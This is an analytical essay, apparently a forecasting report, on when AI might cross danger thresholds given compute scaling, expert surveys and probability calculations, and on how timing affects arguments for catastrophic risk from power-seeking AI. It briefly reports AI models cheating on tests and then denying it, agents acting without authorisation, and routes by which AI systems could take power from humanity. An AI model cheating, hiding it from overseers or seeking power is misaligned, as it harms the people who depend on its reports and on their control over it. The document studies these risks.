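Small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time. At 99% reliability, it completes them 82% of the time. Todd uses this arithmetic to explain how AI can go quickly from useless to useful at a task. But on a project with 200 steps, the agent with 99% reliability succeeds only 13% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

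The objection is stronger for messy work, where reinforcement learning has few checkable answers to learn from. Automating the tidy parts of a job also has limited value. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, making it ten times faster makes the engineer only 1.8 times as productive.

In reply, Todd points out that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, and that AI is also improving fast on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work. Models can grade each other's work where no exact answer exists, since judging a plan is easier than making one. The evidence is mixed, though, because the evaluations that AI designed for METR were useless and progress on real research at OpenAI has been slower.

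If AI's horizon for messy work is 30 times shorter than for tidy tasks but grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length 4.9 doublings later. That is a delay of 20 months if the doubling time is four months, or almost six years at the 14-month doubling time that a compute slowdown could bring. The lag could therefore push full automation of research well beyond the scaling window, and the delay could be much longer if messy skills also improve more slowly.

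Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is the best-known advocate of timelines of several decades, although he still expects AI to transform society. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AI that can do people's jobs. Forecasters who expect the same test scores can therefore disagree by decades about when AI will do most work.

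The survey of 2025 forecasts supports this. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%; the actual score was 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (1.1; the actual score was 1.13). People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, so their accuracy on benchmarks gives little reason to prefer either group's dates.

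Revenue is the best evidence against Erdil's position. If AI were getting better at tests without becoming much more useful, sales should have lagged behind test scores, but sales grew faster than even these forecasters expected. Still, $100 billion in revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, and companies will pay a lot for tools that leave people in charge, so this growth is weaker evidence about whether AI can do the last and hardest parts of people's jobs.

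### Whether language models are the right route

In September 2026, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

LeCun's most specific prediction failed quickly. In 2022 he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Todd reports that GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. LeCun had assumed that a model can't infer what no text states outright. This failure doesn't refute his broader view, since a model could answer questions about tables and still lack a good general understanding of the physical world. But developers no longer rely on text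 alone.

Even if LeCun is right about the route, human-level AI may not be far off. He said in 2025 that it might take several years rather than decades. Growing investment also funds the search for alternatives. Todd estimates that fundamental advances, such as deep learning, have occurred roughly once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one by the end of 2030 is about a third, though it might not be the one needed.

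### Expert panels, definitions and pace

Surveys of experts give later dates than Todd or the AI Futures Project do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in AI.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Condition |
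|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A company would lay off its software engineers before giving up AI | mid-2028 and mid-2030 | since August, no deliberate slowdown |
| Todd's revenue trend | AI earns $10 trillion a year and does most remote work | about 2030 | growth continues |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | no major disruption to science |
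| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The institute's dates assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which makes them earlier than they would be without that condition. Its median expert puts the chance of such agreement at 80%. Since 2050 is the median date if the condition is met, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The panel could also take time to agree after the technology exists.

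The definition used in a survey strongly affects the dates people give, but not always logically. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work, so it should be harder to meet than the institute's, yet its date is eight years earlier. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. A 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that respondents had not worked out a view on either.

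Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert did so substantially. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to High that year, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters expected a score of 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark where the best model reached 82%. They also overestimated some results, forecasting 88% on a programming benchmark where the best score was about 81%. These results cover only one year, but they are a reason to treat 2050 as somewhat late, though they don't justify replacing it with 2028.

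Most of the gap between the forecasts of the institute's experts and AI Futures Project comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Todd reports that the project expects AI to be better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after an automated coder, which means between mid-2029 and mid-2033 on the April medians. That standard is at least as demanding as the institute's, so the difference in definition explains only one to three of the 22 years between Kokotajlo's automated coder and the experts' AGI. Someone who expects bottlenecks in AI research would put the two milestones further apart, perhaps as much as ten years, but the difference in definition would still explain less than half of the gap.

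The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 but a 20% chance that it won't exist by 2035. Genewein and colleagues warn that errors grow so fast under exponential growth that a median may not be very informative for decisions. AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI has already briefly paused its own training, and a long pause of that kind would delay all of the group's dates, even if the group is right about what the technology could do.

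## Calculating the chance that a threshold falls inside the window

The chance that AI crosses a danger threshold before scaling slows depends on how much effective compute will grow by then and how likely it is that the threshold falls within that growth. With illustrative inputs, the chance is about one in three for the years 2027 to 2029. Other defensible inputs put the chance of crossing before the slowdown anywhere from 5% to near certainty, so the calculation is mostly useful for showing which inputs matter.

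*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls models of this type, including Cotra's, compute-centric. The version below uses a range of possible requirements instead of a biological anchor.

### A worked example

Take full automation of AI research as the threshold, since AI has not reached it.

1. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year through 2029 (fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithms). After that it grows 2.1-fold a year (1.5 × 1.4). On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, then 0.32.
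2. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above the level at the end of 2026.
3. The chance of crossing in any period is then the number of orders gained in that period, divided by ten.

For 2027 to 2029, this gives

3 × 1.08 ÷ 10 ≈ 32%

| Period | Orders of magnitude gained | Chance of crossing | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 3.2 | 32% | 10.8% |
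| 2030–2040 | 3.5 | 35% | 3.2% |
| After 2040 | 3.2 | 32% | 3.2%, until the range runs out in 2050 |

Three years of fast growth carry almost as much of the probability as the eleven years that follow.

The growth rates are rounded from earlier sections and the ten orders of magnitude are a guess, so none of these inputs is a forecast. The slower rate for algorithms assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues make but call contestable. If it holds, algorithmic progress slows in proportion when compute growth slows, and a threefold yearly gain falls to about 1.4-fold.

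The last column gives chances as of the end of 2026. The yearly chance of crossing is instead the probability that AI reaches the threshold in a given year if it has not done so before. There is a 68% chance that AI has not reached the threshold by January 2030, so the yearly chance for 2030 is 3.2 ÷ 68, or 4.8%, down from 13.8% in 2029. On either measure, the chance falls by about two thirds when growth slows.

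### How much the inputs matter

The next table varies the range and the date of the slowdown. The percentages are rounded.

| Range of possible thresholds | Fast growth ends after | Chance before the slowdown | From the slowdown to 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 orders | 2027 | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| 5 orders | 2029 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 orders | 2031 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 orders | 2027 | 11% | 42% | 47% |
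| 10 orders | 2029 | 32% | 35% | 32% |
| 10 orders | 2031 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 20 orders | 2027 | 5% | 21% | 74% |
| 20 orders | 2029 | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| 20 orders | 2031 | 27% | 15% | 59% |

Doubling the range halves the chance of crossing the threshold before the slowdown, unless scaling covers the whole range first. With a range of ten orders of magnitude, moving the slowdown by two years changes that chance by 22 percentage points. The two large disputes in the earlier sections, over when chips or money run short and over how much more compute AI needs, therefore have effects of similar size. The third row shows 100% because scaling covers its range of five orders of magnitude by August 2031, before the slowdown. That figure should not be taken literally, because nobody knows that five orders are enough.

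The pace of algorithmic progress after 2029 affects only the second period, but the effect is large. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year even with slow compute growth. The chance for 2030 to 2040 would rise from 35% to 68%, and effective compute would reach the top of the range in the spring of 2040.

Growth will probably slow in stages rather than all at once in 2030, first when the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, then when chip production itself slows. Suppose that effective compute grows 12-fold a year through 2028, 5.2-fold a year for the next three years (2.5-fold from compute and about 2.1-fold from algorithms), and 2.1-fold a year after that. Compared with an abrupt slowdown in 2030, the chance that the threshold falls in 2027 to 2029 drops only from 32% to 29%, but the chance that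 it falls in 2030 or 2031 rises from 6% to 14%.

The example also assumes that enough effective compute will always cross the threshold. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling can never cross it would multiply every figure by 0.8, which gives 26% for 2027 to 2029 and 28% for 2030 to 2040.

Progress toward a threshold beyond automated research, such as the ability to disempower humanity, could speed up once research is automated. Todd estimates that automated research could produce three to five years of progress in less than one year. At the fast rate, that is 3.2 to 5.4 orders of magnitude, at least as much as in all of 2027 to 2029.

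### Whether an even spread is reasonable

The case for an even spread is that nobody knows of a reason to favour one order of magnitude over the next. Aschenbrenner concludes from this in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that people who disagree about the median date for AGI can still agree that the single most likely year comes late in this decade or soon after.

The calculation supports his claim. The median date is mid-2035 with a range of ten orders of magnitude and the end of 2050 with a range of twenty. In both cases, the three most likely years are 2027, 2028 and 2029. A forecaster with a median of 2050 may therefore still have good reason to prepare for the next three years.

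Cotra's estimates, which span seven orders of magnitude from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, give some support for a range of this size. If the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by her measure, spreading the probability evenly over those orders of magnitude gives a 39% chance that the threshold falls in 2027 to 2029.

But an even spread probably puts too little weight on the first order of magnitude for some thresholds and too much for others. AI already does a good deal of AI research, which is a reason to expect full automation of that research soon. Nobody has seen an AI system come close to overpowering humanity, so for that threshold the first order of magnitude should get less weight than the fifth or sixth.

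The shape of the distribution affects these chances even if the midpoint stays the same. If the threshold follows a bell curve centred five orders of magnitude away, with a standard deviation of two, the chance for 2027 to 2029 falls from 32% to 18%, and the chance for 2030 to 2040 rises from 35% to 63%. Effective compute would then pass slowly through the most likely part of the range in the 2030s.

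In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal", meaning that the probability rises to an early peak and then has a long tail. He expects the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when progress has to come mostly from algorithms and researchers have already made the easy improvements. He says his slogan "this decade or bust" means a lower probability per year after that, not zero. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, so he evidently expects a good deal of progress after the peak.

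Even in a compute-centric forecast, the yearly chance of crossing the threshold can rise after 2030 instead of falling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Cotra's 2022 update gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the threshold hasn't already been crossed, that implies a yearly chance of about 2% before 2030 and 5% in the decade after. The yearly chance falls around 2030 only for someone who already puts substantial weight on thresholds that AI could reach in the next few years. People who think the threshold is far away can accept the whole argument about the scaling window and still expect the danger to come later.

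### Todd's split and a sceptical panel

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one and 30% to everything else. In the fast scenario, AI has transformative effects within the next few years. In the medium one, AI has not had these effects by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but the effects arrive before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario in which AI remains a tool for clearly defined tasks and the world looks fairly normal for decades.

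The sceptical comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

| Source | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | After 2035 or never |
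|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, ten orders | 32% | 19% | 48% |
| Todd | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert panel | about 5% | about 9% | about 86% |

The panel gave no figures for 2030 or 2035, so the figures in its row come from spreading the 20% evenly from the survey in spring 2026 to the end of 2039. The three rows also describe different things: automated research, transformative effects, and AGI under the panel's definition, which also requires that it cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A danger threshold could lie below or above any of these.

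Todd's probabilities are close to what an even spread would give. A range of eight orders of magnitude gives his 40% by the end of 2029. Matching his 30% for the next six years then requires progress of about 0.4 orders a year, close to the slow end of his estimate that two years' worth of progress will take three to five years. He says his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Lowering the 40% to 15% is equivalent to choosing a range of about 22 orders, and raising it to 65% is equivalent to choosing about 5, so his uncertainty is about as wide as the table's.

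However, his split implies a smaller drop in the annual probability than his argument suggests. He writes that this probability decreases substantially if AI capable of contributing to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032. On his figures, the yearly chance of crossing is about 15% until the end of 2029 and about 11% from 2030 to 2035, so most of the fall would have to come after 2035.

The panel's implied yearly chance of AGI is about 1.6% until 2039 and about 2.6% in the 2040s, with no early peak. Its experts must think either that AGI is many orders of magnitude away or that something other than compute, such as a missing idea, will determine when it arrives. They may also be too cautious about progress. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

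The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The 2057 date is the better one to compare with Todd's estimate, because his 30% for other outcomes includes the possibility that AGI doesn't come for a very long time.

The same experts gave a 35% chance, on average, that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. They apparently think AI could change the world enormously without meeting the survey's definition of AGI, and it may cross some danger thresholds before it meets that definition.

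### If 2030 arrives without a crossing

Suppose a forecaster can't choose between ranges of five, ten and twenty orders of magnitude and gives each a weight of one third. The chance of crossing the threshold in 2027 to 2029 is then 38%, the average of the chances under the three ranges. If the window passes without a crossing, that is evidence that the threshold is higher than people thought.

If AI still hasn't automated its own research by the end of 2029, the three ranges should no longer have equal weight. The shortest range gave a 65% chance that this would have happened by then, so its weight falls from 33% to 19%, while the weight of the longest rises to 45%. With these weights, the chance of crossing the threshold in 2030 is 6.0%. Keeping the old weights would give 8.3%, more than a third too high.

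If the forecaster uses only one range, this effect goes in the wrong direction. In the ten-order example, the yearly chance rises from 4.8% in 2030 to 9.1% in 2040 and 100% in 2050, because the forecaster remains certain that the threshold lies within ten orders of magnitude, even though years of failure should make them doubt it.

Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. As Epoch AI explains, the basic version treats each calendar year as an attempt to build AGI. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but that chance is unknown, so each failure lowers the estimate of it.

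The report, which also appears under Open Philanthropy's name, requires four choices: the chance of success on the first attempt, a number of "virtual successes" that sets how quickly failures change the estimate, the date at which to start counting, and what counts as an attempt. With one virtual success and a first chance of 1/N, the chance on the next attempt after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n)

Suppose that each order of magnitude of effective compute counts as one attempt and that N is 10. The first order of magnitude has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, as in the worked example. By the end of 2029, after 3.2 failed attempts, the next has a 7.6% chance. Interpolating smoothly for fractions of an attempt gives a 26% chance of crossing in 2027 to 2029, 17% in 2030 to 2040, and 57% later or never. The yearly chance falls from 8.8% in 2029 to 2.6% in 2030, then keeps falling to 2.0%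 in 2040.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Developers have already added perhaps eight orders of magnitude of effective compute since GPT-2 in 2019 without automating AI research. If those count as eight failures, the chance for 2027 to 2029 drops from 26% to 16%. However, counting them assumes that GPT-2 was as likely to be close to automating AI research as today's models are, which is hard to believe given how much of that work AI now does.

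The definition of an attempt matters even more for the argument about the window. If each calendar year is an attempt and N is again 10, the yearly chance goes from 8.3% in 2029 to 7.7% in 2030, whether or not compute growth slows. The chance falls sharply around 2030 only if progress depends on compute and research effort, so a forecaster who expects AGI to come from a lucky idea has little reason to predict that fall.

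### Revenue and capability move together

The date of the slowdown and the distance to the threshold tend to be correlated, because revenue from more capable models funds further scaling. The calculation so far has treated them as independent.

Suppose the range is equally likely to be five or twenty orders of magnitude, and fast growth is equally likely to end after 2027 or after 2031. If the two are independent, the chance of crossing the threshold before the slowdown is 38%, the average of four rows in the sensitivity table. If the short range always goes with the late slowdown and the long range with the early one, the chance is 53%. Treating revenue and capability as independent therefore understates the chance of crossing inside the window.

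It also overstates the chance of a crossing after the slowdown. If the two always go together, reaching the slowdown without a crossing means that the threshold is distant and that the yearly chance of crossing it is less than 2% for the following decade. The real connection is looser, so the true figure in this example should lie between 38% and 53%.

### Deliberate slowdowns

All of these figures assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose, and Todd's split excludes a major pause. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice within three months in 2026, but pauses that short hardly affect the result. At 12-fold annual growth, a month's delay reduces growth by 0.09 of an order of magnitude, which lowers the chance by less than one percentage point in the ten-order example. Even if every leading developer stopped training and research for two years from January 2027, the chance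 for 2027 to 2029 might fall only from 32% to 23%, because chip factories would keep running and developers would return to much larger data centres. If computing capacity also stopped growing for those two years, the chance would fall to 11%. Pauses are also more likely in scenarios where AI is getting close to a danger threshold, because companies and governments will have more reasons to stop, such as the unauthorised behaviour by its agents that preceded OpenAI's pauses. If people do respond to such warnings, a forecast that applies the same delay to every scenario will understate the danger in slow scenarios and overstate it in fast ones.

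## What the risk argument loses if the threshold comes late

If AI crosses a danger threshold in 2040 instead of 2028, the case for acting now becomes weaker. The delay is much weaker evidence that AI can't cause a catastrophe, or won't cause one this century. How much the risk argument loses also depends on which version is used. Some versions depend on AI rapidly improving itself, others depend on ordinary scaling continuing, and a few would hold even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow.

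### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The best-known argument that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from the singularity hypothesis, that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom thinks this would probably take between minutes and years, so one system could dominate the world before anyone had time to respond. He and Yudkowsky argue that this would be dangerous because an intelligent system can have almost any goal, and power is useful for most goals.

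The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt the first step:

1. Sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. World population once grew so fast that a famous model from 1960 implied it would become infinite by 2026.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.
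3. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine tenths of a program can run infinitely fast but the last tenth can't run any faster, the program becomes only ten times faster.
4. Chip factories, energy and the laws of physics limit growth.
5. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains.

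The fifth reason has held up worst. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, first published a year later, rises exponentially. But the horizon grows more slowly than the effective compute behind it. The second reason is still a serious obstacle, though no one yet knows whether AI's growing help with research will outweigh it.

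Thorstad is also arguing against the prospect of a very large increase in intelligence. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The burst Todd considers possible is much smaller than the one Bostrom described, but it could be enough to reach some thresholds.

A singularity in the strict mathematical sense is harder to reach still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that when capability grows in steps, it becomes infinite in finite time only if

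total length of all the steps is finite, and total of all the increases is infinite

If the first generation of AI takes a year to build, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years, which would be a singularity. That can't happen if every generation takes at least a month to train. But a system that doubled its capability every month would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year. So AI could improve dangerously fast even if a singularity is impossible.

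In "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk", Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) find neither side fully convincing. Like Thorstad, they want more evidence that smarter systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. But they point out that this only has to hold until AI far exceeds human ability. They also note that each improvement could take years of trial and error. Finally, they raise a problem for both sides. To say that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence, we need a scale on which one system can be, say, 10% more intelligent than another, and such a scale may not exist.

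### Arguments that don't need recursive improvement

The usual reply to Thorstad is that ordinary scaling could produce dangerous systems without an intelligence explosion. He welcomes such arguments, but he thinks they face three difficulties that Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoided. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so it is harder for one system to take over. If AI is less than godlike, somebody has to show how it could cause a catastrophe. And if the danger is further off, it is less obvious why anyone should act today.

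Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed argument of this kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them.
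2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power with serious effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
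6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of Carlsmith's six premises includes self-improvement, and he says he relies less than others do on very rapid progress or on one actor dominating the world. He multiplied rough probabilities for the premises and got about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in 2022.

His argument is compatible with slow scaling, as long as scaling eventually produces the systems in the first premise. It is also compatible with a new idea replacing scaling. The terms are easy to confuse. *is the argument that ai is an xrisk valid*, a forum post by a co-author of a philosophy paper on the subject, calls its first premise the "Singularity" claim, but the premise is only that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. It requires neither recursive improvement nor a date.

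Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could gain power. The systems might be far more capable than people, which a singularity would make possible. There might be so many copies that they could take power by cooperating. People might also hand power to the systems because they are useful, as an army might let AI control its drones. Individual systems could be much less capable in the second and third cases than in the first.

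| Route to catastrophe | Needs recursive improvement? | Needs further scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system takes over (Bostrom and Yudkowsky) | Yes | Enough to start the process |
| Systems better than the best humans seek power (Carlsmith) | No | Yes, or a new idea in its place |
| Many copies cooperate to take power (Bales and colleagues) | No | More chips, and probably better models |
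| People hand over power (Bales and colleagues) | No | Perhaps very little |
| People misuse AI | No | None, where the ability already exists |

### How resource limits affect the reply

Without recursive improvement, the risk argument loses the most promising way for AI to progress despite a chip shortage. Thorstad's third and fourth reasons also apply to ordinary scaling, because both depend on factories and electricity. If he is right about recursion, and chips or money run short around 2029, the argument from scaling has to rely on the slow growth that follows.

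The effect of a slowdown depends on how far away the threshold is. In the preceding section's worked example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year through 2029 and 2.1-fold a year afterwards. If the threshold is 1,000 times the late-2026 level, AI would cross it before growth slowed. If it is a million times that level, the slowdown would delay the crossing from mid-2032 to summer 2038, and if it is a billion times, from spring 2035 to late 2047. The reply to Thorstad holds in all three cases, but it describes an emergency of the 2020s only in the first.

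A slowdown has less effect on the risk from running many copies of a model. If effective compute for running models also grows 2.1-fold a year, companies could run about 1,700 times as many copies of a given model in 2040 as in 2030. Epoch AI adds that companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But many copies are dangerous only if they cooperate against people and are good enough at the relevant tasks. Running more copies may not provide an ability the model lacks, such as planning a year ahead.

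Ordinary scaling brought AI to the threshold for serious cyberattacks while people were still directing most of the research, so at least one severe danger does not require a singularity.

### An objection that has nothing to do with timing

Carlsmith's argument could also fail for a reason unrelated to compute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the idea that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for most goals. He points out that money is useful to nearly everyone, but few people would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too. To show that power's usefulness would lead to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

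Turner and colleagues showed mathematically in 2021 that, in certain models, most possible sets of goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, and so to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies that we can't learn which goals an agent will have by counting the possible ones. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals far more likely than others.

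Thorstad also thinks today's language models understand moral limits well enough to avoid the crude mistakes in older examples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does during a long task, and most of the models that AISI caught cheating would not admit it. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of AI agents causing harm in pursuit of a goal, but Thorstad is right that no known case comes close to an AI seeking permanent control over humanity.

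If this objection succeeds, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are improbable whether the systems arrive in 2028 or 2040, but other dangers would remain. Bales and colleagues note that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of gaining power, and this danger doesn't depend on the systems developing that goal themselves. Kirk-Giannini, a coauthor of that paper, later reassessed the traditional argument in light of recent criticism and concluded that there is still cause for serious concern, according to the abstract in MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*.

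### Three conclusions and three dates

People who discuss AI risk often move between three conclusions: that a catastrophe is possible at some point, that it is likely this century, and that action is urgent now. The table shows how each conclusion depends on when AI systems become able to disempower humanity.

| Conclusion | Able in 2028 | Able in 2040 | Never able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible at some time | Holds | Holds | Fails for AI takeover; other dangers remain |
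| Catastrophe is likely this century | Depends on whether safeguards fail | Almost the same, with more time to prepare | Fails for AI takeover |
| Action is urgent now | Holds | Holds mainly for slow preparations | Holds only for other dangers |

The first conclusion doesn't depend on a date, so a slowdown can't refute it. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't require the systems to arrive within any particular period, and that he picked 2070 partly because many of his readers will live to see whether he was right. But the first conclusion also supports very little, because many catastrophes are possible at some time and nobody can prepare for all of them at once.

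For the second conclusion, the date matters less than whether safeguards work. A threshold in 2040 leaves 60 years of the century, compared with 72 for one in 2028. Carlsmith's estimate can be split into two factors:

risk by 2070 = chance that the systems arrive by then × chance of catastrophe if they do

He puts the product at more than 10%. Suppose it is exactly 10% and the chance of arrival is 60%, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply for AGI by 2065. The second factor, the chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive, is then about 17%. If a compute slowdown cut the chance of arrival by 2070 to 40%, the risk would fall to about 7%. If arrival were certain, the risk would be about 17%. On numbers like these, catastrophe isn't likely in the ordinary sense even with an early threshold. Bales and colleagues advise reading such arguments as claims that catastrophe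 is plausible rather than highly probable, and describe those who regard extinction as the default outcome as a small but vocal group.

AI might not reach a very distant threshold this century. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, growth of 2.1-fold a year would cover the whole range by 2082, but computing power alone would have to grow more than a billionfold after 2029. Thorstad's warning about sustained growth applies to half a century of slow scaling as well as to a fast intelligence explosion. If growth stopped in 2050, half of the range would not be reached.

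The third conclusion depends most on timing, but it weakens only gradually as the threshold moves later. A safeguard helps only if it is ready when AI crosses the threshold. The benefit of starting now instead of three years from now is therefore proportional to the chance that AI crosses during the three years when only the early start would have the safeguard ready.

| Time needed to build the safeguard | When an early start makes the difference | Chance on Todd's figures | Chance on the expert panel's figures |
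|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2027–2029 | 40% | about 5% |
| Five years | 2032–2034 | 15% | about 4.5% |

These percentages assume that each forecast's probability for 2030 to 2035 is spread evenly over the six years. The two forecasts also describe somewhat different events. An early start is worth about eight times as much on Todd's figures as on the panel's for quick measures, but only about three times as much for slow ones, such as training specialists, negotiating a treaty or redesigning insecure software. So people who disagree strongly about the next three years should disagree much less about slow preparations.

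Thorstad has a good argument against starting safety work too early. Safety methods designed for older, logic-based expert systems might be useless for today's neural networks, and current methods could be useless for future systems. People in the future will also know more and have more money to spend on the problem. In Into AI Safety's interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues for working on AI risk, but its list of objections includes the possibility that today's work will prove irrelevant.

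The seriousness of this objection depends on why the threshold comes late. If the cause is a shortage of chips, the dangerous systems of 2040 may be larger versions of today's, and methods developed now could still apply. But much of today's technical work will be wasted if the delay occurs because language models are the wrong route. In either case, computer security, laboratory screening and laws that hold developers responsible would keep more of their value.

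### How delay could make AI safer

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time for each step in capability. Progress that takes five months when effective compute grows 12-fold a year would take about 17 months if it grew 2.1-fold. Models solved AISI's Zero Energy test almost as soon as it was ready, and such tests would stay useful for longer after a slowdown.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that extra time could ease. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. At the current pace, a model can be obsolete before anyone has measured the harm it did. With slower progress, governments could learn from one generation of models before the next arrived. They could also pass laws to match what companies have promised. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks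 in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary.

Slower progress also gives people more chances to correct mistakes. If AI systems start to seek power in small ways, developers can change how they train them before the systems can seek it on a large scale. This would reduce the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise in particular. In the example above, if extra time halved the chance of catastrophe after arrival, the risk by 2070 would fall from 7% to about 3%.

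None of this happens automatically. Companies could use the extra years to put AI in charge of more things while its abilities hardly change, which is the third route to power that Bales and colleagues describe. Interest in safety may also fall if people take a few quiet years as proof that the danger was imaginary.

### How danger could grow while the frontier stands still

Existing abilities can keep getting cheaper even if progress at the frontier slows. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate their fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed AI task. The last column shows a slower fall, with 1.5-fold a year from chips and only 1.4-fold from algorithms, in case algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

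| Years from now | Cost if it falls fourfold a year | Cost if it falls 2.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | about $240,000 | about $12 million |
| 8 | about $15,000 | about $2.6 million |
| 10 | just under $1,000 | about $600,000 |

Even in the slower case, a small business or criminal group would be able to do something in ten years that only the richest companies can do today. Actual prices have fallen faster than in either column. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, though part of that decline comes from competition between suppliers, who can't sell below cost for long.

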